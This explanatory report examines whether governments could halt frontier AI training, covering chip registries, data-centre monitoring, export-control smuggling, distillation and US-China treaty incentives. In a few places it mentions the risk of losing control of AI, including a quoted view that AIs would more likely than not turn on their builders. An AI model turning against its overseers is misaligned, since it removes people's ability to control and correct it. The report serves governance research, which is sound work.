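OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which the 16 chips could perform in about a year and a half. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that OpenAI later used about the same amount of compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that does much better than GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge.

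#### The dispute over the rate

The lowest of the three rates comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and only covered pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on a capability index fell for models from 2023 to 2025. The median was 16-fold a year, and the average was about 60-fold when he gave more weight to the scores he trusted most.

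Scher's results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a critic commenting on his post took that range as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also said that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, inflated the average. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Stronger objections are that companies may tune newer models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute every time someone runs them. The critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year. Scher's own best guess was 20-fold, but he thought 13-fold was quite likely too.

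Other estimates fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is 6-fold, or 9-fold for the most efficient models alone. Ho's current best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Unlike Ho's 2024 paper, Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an ability more cheaply once someone has shown that it is possible. Catch-up is the relevant measure for the group with 16 chips, and it can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's answers.

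*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, provides the best reason to expect a slower rate. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Those innovations, together with others from the literature, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Ho reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

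If many innovations work like this, a small group gains much less from them than a large company does. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply progress of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, a size close to the limit for 16 chips. But they had to extrapolate that figure from runs a hundred thousand times smaller, and they left out improvements in data and in the later stages of training.

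| Fall in compute needed each year | Years until 16 chips could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Years until they could match GPT-6 Astra (about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The figures in every row depend on the assumptions that the rate stays constant, that the small group knows the best methods and has the data, and that those methods work on a small cluster. These assumptions favor the group, since companies keep many of their methods secret. But the calculation leaves out better chips, which would help the group. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If the group spent the same amount on newer chips, the 5.7 years in the second row would fall to about 4.6.

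A halt would probably slow the rate as well. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models, and from using known methods in larger runs, and a halt would limit both. The times in the table therefore suit a world in which one country stops and others continue, and are likely too short for a world that had stopped frontier training.

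### Copying a model without its weights

Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's model without seeing the weights. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Ho notes that it kept 97% of BERT's abilities but took only 3% as much compute to train.

Modern distillation can work with relatively few examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its reasoning model R1. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its abilities. A company can look for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it cannot stop distillation completely while it sells answers to the public. Keeping the weights on a guarded server therefore does more to prevent theft of the weights than to prevent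 copying of the model's abilities.

Distillation may help explain how companies with far less compute stay close to the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete.

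The gap between closed and open models varies a good deal from one release to the next. According to Raschka, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the first closed model reached the same score. The gap was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The true average could therefore be closer to eight months than four.

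Open models have become commercially useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic earns revenue from.

Suspending a model might delay access to similar abilities by only a few months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Washington took it offline the same month. On 4 November, 148 days after the release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. Even if the US order had stayed in force, anyone with a suitable server could have downloaded a model of similar general ability within five months. The delay might have been longer if Moonshot learned from Fable 5's answers, but whether it did is not publicly known. A general score is also a poor measure of hacking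 ability, which was what worried the officials.

### When AI does the research

Barnett's plan includes limits on research, which today would mostly restrict people. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government could keep track of them and would probably notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. If AI systems could do the same work, someone with the weights and enough chips could continue the research without those researchers.

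The best public evidence on how near this is comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports their conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without that help.

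The estimate is uncertain. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Well-specified tasks are also the kind on which AI improves fastest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Anthropic said the missing details could speed up other developers. If so, withholding them helps with containment, but it leaves governments with less evidence.

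OpenAI shows signs of the same change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged "very-high-effort code" on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This suggests programmers are getting more done, but programming is only part of research.

If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the compute requirement would fall 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and the group with 16 chips would close its gap in 2.8 years instead of 5.7. This is only an illustration, because METR did not measure algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration might also be limited if the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large training runs, because AI systems doing research would then need large data centres to find those methods, just as human researchers do. Ho thinks this could restrain AI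 that improves itself, but he considers the evidence shaky.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that wanted to act before AI could do most of the research might have little time.

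### The attempt to control encryption

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people around the world were soon using it. Customs officials investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

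The controls had more effect on companies. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in the United States and offered foreigners a version with only 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of those keys in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Foreign competitors were free to sell stronger products, and online shopping needed encryption that customers could trust. A federal court also ruled in 1996 that source code was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2000 the government relented and let companies export strong encryption to most of the world.

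The precedent fits open-weight models well. An American export rule cannot recall a model once Moonshot has published it, just as it could not recall PGP, and a ban on American open models would leave foreign ones available. The precedent also shows that controls can work for years on products from companies that obey the law, as Anthropic did in June, even when determined users can get around them.

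The comparison with encryption fits the making of new models poorly. Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of the encryption program PGP largely by himself, and it ran on an ordinary personal computer. Even if the government had stopped every American software company from working on encryption, someone abroad could have written an equivalent from published mathematics. Nobody can yet train a frontier model with so few resources. Encryption also protected the people who used it, so banks, retailers and civil liberties groups joined in opposing the government's controls. A model that could help someone make a weapon would have fewer respectable defenders, though open models in general have many.

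### What governments can still contain

AI models differ most from reactors when anyone can download them. The difference is much smaller for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra run in data centres that their makers use or control, and customers receive only the answers. The June shutdown showed that a government can cut off such a model within hours if the company cooperates and nobody has stolen the weights. Keeping the weights safe is the less certain of these conditions. The AI Futures Project doubts that the companies could stop a determined foreign state from stealing them.

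A thief would also get only one model, and its weights would not improve on their own. Within months, other companies' models would probably be better. That would reduce the stolen model's commercial and military value, but not the danger from anything it could already do. To train a stronger successor, the thief would still need many thousands of chips, the power to run them, and people or AI systems that knew how. Until training methods improve a great deal, building the next frontier model will require a large data center, which governments can find.

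The basic principles of a nuclear bomb have been public for decades, so states try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which take large facilities to produce. Governments could control chips and data centres for AI in the same way, but failing to detect a site would be more serious. An enrichment plant that inspectors overlook for a year produces enough uranium for a limited number of bombs, while a data centre that they overlook for a few months could produce a model that anyone can copy without limit.

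## How far control of chips and data centres could go

Even if governments cannot recall a model, they could still control the hardware needed to train the next one. People who think governments could enforce a halt therefore want to start with the few companies that make or own that hardware.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmakers print the circuits of advanced chips with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, the standard method for printing the finest patterns. Each one is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page by Yudkowsky and Soares for If Anyone Builds It. ASML sold 44 in 2024, few enough for a government to track each one. The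 Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that the processor can fetch a model's weights quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The US government has restricted its export to China since December 2024, so Huawei can run short of memory even when a Chinese factory has made enough processors.

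TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the AI processors that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, while China's SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older equipment. A government with authority over TSMC could cap its output, license each design or close a production line. American export rules apply to many foreign factories that use American technology, and the US government used them in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. Barnett thinks governments would find it much easier to track new chips than those already sold, because so few factories make them and new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature.

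Chip sellers know who first bought each chip, and officials can require a licence for the sale. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Officials could count the chips in these companies' data centres, inspect the wiring and cut off the power.

Existing US controls mostly restrict which countries and customers can get chips. An American company needs no federal licence to install a hundred thousand of them in Texas, so officials would need new powers to control most of the chips in the United States.

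### The chips and buildings that exist now

Researchers count AI computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million, or roughly a quarter, which implies a total nearer 20 million. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total would reach 40 to 50 million around the end of 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

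The largest AI data centres are easy to notice because they can use as much power as a large city. In November 2026 the data centre that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee could supply about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

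Epoch AI's researchers find AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimate their electrical power from visible cooling equipment. They expect these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government could find much more on its own territory, because it can demand records from electricity companies and chip sellers.

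A government would have to rely on satellites and spies to find data centres abroad. A state could hide a data centre inside a mountain, but the site would still need power. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate on the If Anyone Builds It site that diesel generators would burn about one tanker of fuel a day to power 10,000 advanced chips, and about 20 tankers a day to power 200,000.

Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. But a 100-megawatt site could run more than 60,000 H100 equivalents if it used about 1.6 kilowatts for each, as New Carlisle does. That would be enough to repeat the training computation of GPT-6 Astra in about 14 months.

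### What a halt would require

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists what governments would need for a halt. It describes 35 measures in six groups and grades how ready the technology for each one was in July 2025.

| What governments would control | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
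|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections; continuous monitoring of data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Chip production | Watching for new factories; confirming that a factory has shut down | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting working factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
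| Use of chips | Compute thresholds; monitoring or restrictions at the data centre | Capability thresholds; deciding which sites to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them | Controls inside chips; monitoring by software; limits on consumer computers |
| AI developers | Reports on capabilities; outside tests; whistleblowers; espionage | Safety inspections; auditors inside companies | AI systems as auditors |
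| Spread of models | Restricted access; limits on open release | Security for weights and for research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that nobody can retrain for harm |
| Research | Tracking researchers; instructing models not to help with AI research | Defining forbidden research; monitoring researchers' work | |

The grades cover only technical feasibility. For example, it would be technically easy for a government to track where AI researchers live and whom they work for, but many of those researchers would consider it intolerable.

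Most of the measures that are ready depend on people, such as inspectors, informants and customs officers. Most measures without a prototype would build controls into chips, software or models. A government that only wanted chips switched off could therefore start with existing measures. If it wanted the same chips to keep serving customers, it would need a reliable way to check what they were doing, and the methods for that are much less mature.

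Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring and restrictions at the data centre as ready, which looks too generous. That category covers both a switch that turns chips off and outside measurements that reveal what chips are doing. In 2026 Barnett wrote that methods for telling training from inference still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

The paper compares five plans that use these measures in different combinations. The simplest is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could easily check that a factory had stopped, without needing to know how anyone was using existing chips. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control of existing chips or research, if governments acted soon enough.

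That now looks optimistic. At 40% of their top speed, 40 million H100 equivalents can perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, roughly 500 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Most of those chips are serving customers, and no single company owns them all. But New Carlisle alone, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents, could perform more than twice Astra's training computation in three months. A moratorium would stop this stock from growing, but unless governments also controlled the chips already sold, companies could keep training stronger models for years.

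Another plan assumes that leaders act only after serious harm. They would start with an emergency shutdown, which would be fairly simple if the dangerous system ran only in data centres, and then set up worldwide monitoring.

### Knowing where the chips are

Under a chip registry, the maker would record each chip's serial number, every later owner would report a sale or a move, and inspectors would check the register against the chips in data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry, along with identity checks on buyers like those banks make on new customers. The paper calls this plan a "pause button", and one author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

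If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a registry that listed only new chips would cover about 62% of it after one year and 85% after two. The remaining 15% would be the chips that exist now, equivalent to 40 to 50 million H100s, so older chips would still matter even as their share shrank.

A registry also depends on owners telling the truth, so researchers want chips that can prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. But someone who extracted the secret key could answer from another machine near the server.

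Technology for checking a chip's location has advanced since Barnett and colleagues graded it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Barnett thinks location checks would have to be always on, and that a chip should stop working if it cannot confirm where it is, because a smuggler would leave optional software off.

Some proposals would let a regulator disable chips remotely. Under offline licensing, one of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend, a chip would run only while it held a valid digital licence. Officials could stop a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence, even if they could not find it. But whichever government issued the licences could also shut down data centres in other countries. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied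 that the chip had any and has argued that kill switches would give hackers a way in. Many foreign buyers would probably prefer a weaker chip that the US government could not turn off.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results after every step, so traffic between them is heavy and their power use rises and falls together. When the company runs a finished model, small groups of chips work separately and the load follows customer demand. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic without reading anyone's data.

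Governments could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the groups must exchange two bytes per weight, or two terabytes, after each training step. Over a link of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, and a training run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes of text and would pass through the same link almost at once.

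Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the company adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, so from outside, the data centre might look like one serving a busy chatbot. Inspectors could ask for records of the work and rerun a random sample on machines they trusted, but the company would have to allow its weights to be copied onto those machines.

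Barnett says that if states do not trust any of these methods, they could power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states check. This is much easier to verify, but it would end the income from existing models, and the economic cost would be closer to that of a complete shutdown than of a pause in training.

### What a compute threshold catches

Laws already use compute thresholds to decide which companies must report. The EU's notification rule applies above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report serious safety incidents. A halt could use the same measure to ban training above a threshold, which neither law does.

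The table shows what it would take to reach various thresholds in 90 days, using the same assumptions about speed and power as before.

| Size of training run | H100 equivalents needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 50 megawatts |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra, estimated) | 300,000 | 470 megawatts |

A company that wants to finish a training run the size of Astra's in three months needs one of the largest data centres in the world. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only half the power of the sites that Epoch AI already finds hard to spot. A government can make companies at home declare such sites and punish those that don't. It would be much less sure of finding them in a country that refused to cooperate.

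At a declared site, inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers and see how long they had been running. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and running time gives the most computation the site could have performed, even if the company's logs are false. Inspectors would need records or some way to monitor the work to find out whether the company used the chips to train one large model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions.

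A company might also split training to stay below a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP. It could train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stop, and later resume from the same weights. Regulators can close that loophole by adding up all the computation used to train a model. They would find it harder to decide how much to count when a company starts with another company's open weights, or trains on text generated by a larger model.

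Some strong models fall below the compute threshold without their developers cheating. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law.

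A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous training but requires far more inspection. The draft international agreement behind Barnett's plan would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A run drawing half a megawatt uses no more power than many ordinary factories, so inspectors could not rely on satellites to find it and would have to trace the chips.

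### What has leaked through export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have tried to evade the restrictions ever since. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

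The cases researchers can document are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is the price of roughly 450 chips at $30,000 each.

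Prosecutors allege smuggling on a far larger scale than has been documented. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with planning to route $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that US officials suspected a Thai company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars of Supermicro servers, with Alibaba among the final customers. The documented and alleged amounts differ so much that nobody outside the investigations can say with confidence how much hardware gets past the controls.

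#### Megaspeed

The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was one of Nvidia's bigger customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a New York Times investigation found that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and alleged that it had made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Tom's Hardware also reported that US officials had noticed a mismatch between the company's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

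The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. But Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by export rules and will usually not get one. Four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any chips had reached forbidden users (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List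 by Commerce*, 2026). The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has announced no charges.

Whatever the investigators conclude, officials spotted a suspicious mismatch by comparing imports with buildings, which is how a registry is supposed to work. They then took about two years to blacklist the company. The world's AI computing power grew several-fold in that time, so a halt would require much faster enforcement.

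#### The law on chips after sale

Export licences and blacklists control sales, but they don't show where chips go afterwards. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export and make sellers report suspected diversion. In 2026, Barnett was still urging governments to adopt such a requirement. The Commerce Department also loosened one part of US policy in January 2026, when it began to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. It had previously expected to refuse them.

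The central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is only about 0.3% of the world's current stock. A leak of that size might matter little in a commercial race, but it could be disastrous for a halt if one organisation gathered enough of the chips in one place, because about 75,000 H100s could repeat Astra's training computation in a year. Barnett similarly notes that although large companies own a growing share of all chips, the number outside their data centres is also growing. That number determines whether someone could carry out a secret training run.

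### Training across many small sites

Someone with enough chips might not need to gather them in one place. In distributed training, groups of chips in different locations each train on part of the data and periodically combine their results. Combining results less often lets the groups use slower connections, but their copies of the model then diverge, which can make training less efficient.

Distributed training works, but so far only on a much smaller scale than frontier training. In early 2026 a group that pooled computers over the internet announced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,000 times less than Astra. Large companies have more experience linking distant sites, but they use fast private cables between data centres that inspectors could easily find. Barnett notes that both frontier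 companies and smaller groups are still publishing better methods.

A secret project using clusters of 16 H100s would need about 4,700 sites to match Astra's training computation in a year, even if slow connections didn't reduce its efficiency. The chips would cost more than $2 billion. A criminal group would find that very difficult, but a state might manage it, particularly if it controlled the local police and internet companies.

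Governments could respond by limiting the memory of any cluster they do not monitor, which would restrict the size of the model it could train. They could also lower the number of chips people may keep without inspection, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Barnett thinks a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic, and a lower limit on chips would bring inspectors into many more ordinary businesses and universities. His plan would also restrict research on distributed training, before the methods improve enough to make these steps necessary.

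### How long control would last, and against whom

Hardware controls would work best against American companies. Their largest data centres are in known places, their employees could report cheating, and none of them could replace a few hundred thousand confiscated chips in secret. With the necessary laws, the US government could probably prevent them from training models much larger than today's for as long as it wanted.

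Small groups elsewhere could not get that many chips. If governments limited each group to 16 chips, it would probably be two to ten years before they could train a model as capable as Astra, depending on how fast training methods improve.

Other countries have much less power over China. Foreign suppliers can limit Chinese companies' computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Despite the shortage, Moonshot and DeepSeek have stayed within months of the frontier, and China already has enough chips for large training runs.

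The limit on China's chip production may not last either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made working chips. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain. If 2030 is right, the Dutch and American governments have about four years before they lose much of their control over how many advanced chips China can make. They have never controlled how China uses the chips it already has, so a halt there would depend on Beijing.

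## Whether the United States and China could stop together

Neither Washington nor Beijing can order the other to stop developing AI, so a lasting halt would need both governments to agree to one and keep to it. Many politicians think they never would, because if one state slowed down, its rival would overtake it and gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Both governments know this, so neither slows down, even if each would prefer that both did.

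People in both the United States and China argue that restricting AI would set their country back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that lobbyists seem to have turned Congress against strict safety rules by arguing that they would give away America's lead. The Chinese government retreated from its stricter proposals amid warnings that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

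### When racing pays

In the race argument, states face a prisoner's dilemma, and the conclusion depends on how each state values the possible outcomes. Suppose a government scores winning the race safely at 10, both states stopping at 7, losing at 2, and a catastrophe that harms everyone, such as losing control of the AI, at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected score is 6 before accounting for catastrophe. The table shows how the scores change with the chance that a race ends in catastrophe.

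| Chance of catastrophe | Race while the rival stops | Both stop | Both race | Stop while the rival races | Chance of catching a cheat needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 20% | 8 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 30% | 7 | 7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0% |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0% |

If the danger is below 30% and cheating can't be detected, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 30%, a government that trusts its rival to stop would rather stop too, because winning alone is too dangerous. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so two governments that would both prefer to stop together could end up racing only because neither trusted the other.

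The last column covers the case where a state that catches its rival cheating starts racing again in time to have an even chance of winning, so the rival has less to gain by cheating. If the danger is 10%, cheating stops being worthwhile once the other state has a 56% chance of noticing in time.

These scores are invented, and different ones could change the result. The table treats a catastrophe as only a little worse than losing. A government that scored human extinction at −50 would prefer to stop alongside its rival once the chance of catastrophe passed 5%. Stopping alone could also make sense if a second racer made catastrophe much more likely. If the chance were 50% with one racer and 90% with two, stopping alone would score 1 under the table's original scores, and racing would score 0.6.

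Treasury Secretary Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause is most plausible if Chinese leaders see little danger in winning the AI race. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks the danger to the winner is the main difference between AI and nuclear weapons. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that a country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. An agreement would serve both countries if their leaders believed him, but if only one side did, the other would still have reason to cheat.

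### How long a lead would last

If the United States held back, its lead over China would shrink gradually. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the current gap at four to eight months, but expects Chinese companies to take about a year to close it because they would have less to copy.

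Suppose the United States leads China by six months of progress at the normal pace. If China would need 12 months to catch up after the United States stopped, then Chinese companies must progress at about half their usual speed when they have no American progress to copy. The same assumption gives an estimate of what would happen if the United States only slowed down.

| American pace | Months until China draws level, if its pace stays the same | Months until China draws level, if half its pace depends on American progress |
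|---|---|---|
| Halted | 6 | 12 |
| Half speed | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 | 48 |

The total delay is the same in every row of a column. At half speed for 24 months, American companies make 12 months of progress and fall 12 months behind where they would have been, just as they would in a 12-month halt. The United States can choose when to use its lead for caution, but it cannot delay by more than six or twelve months in total without giving up that lead.

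In practice, the United States could pause for less time than its full lead over China. If a new frontier model takes three months to train, American companies would have to resume at least three months before China caught up. Officials would also have to measure the gap between American and Chinese models, which companies in both countries may be keeping secret, and a mistake of a few months could use up most of the lead.

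Slower American work would plausibly slow China too, because distillation lets followers learn from the answers of a leader's models, but how much is a guess. Chinese companies develop and publish their own methods, and they could win customers and perhaps researchers from American companies that had stopped. If only a quarter of Chinese progress depended on the United States, an American halt would last eight months instead of 12.

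Racing may not protect the lead either. The AI Futures Project points out that if Chinese spies could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it, the company would lose its months of advantage. Slowing down while urgently improving security might therefore leave the United States further ahead when it mattered most. But the security work would have to succeed, and a company can do much of it without slowing down.

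Kokotajlo doesn't expect a year to be enough time to make superintelligence safe, and he doubts that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research. Scher and colleagues want governments to be able to wait for decades. They warn that even if the United States and China both stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries made it stop too.

### Three designs for an agreement

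Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells a story in which a US-Chinese deal, called Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* takes a third approach, copying the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

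| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Nuclear-style safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
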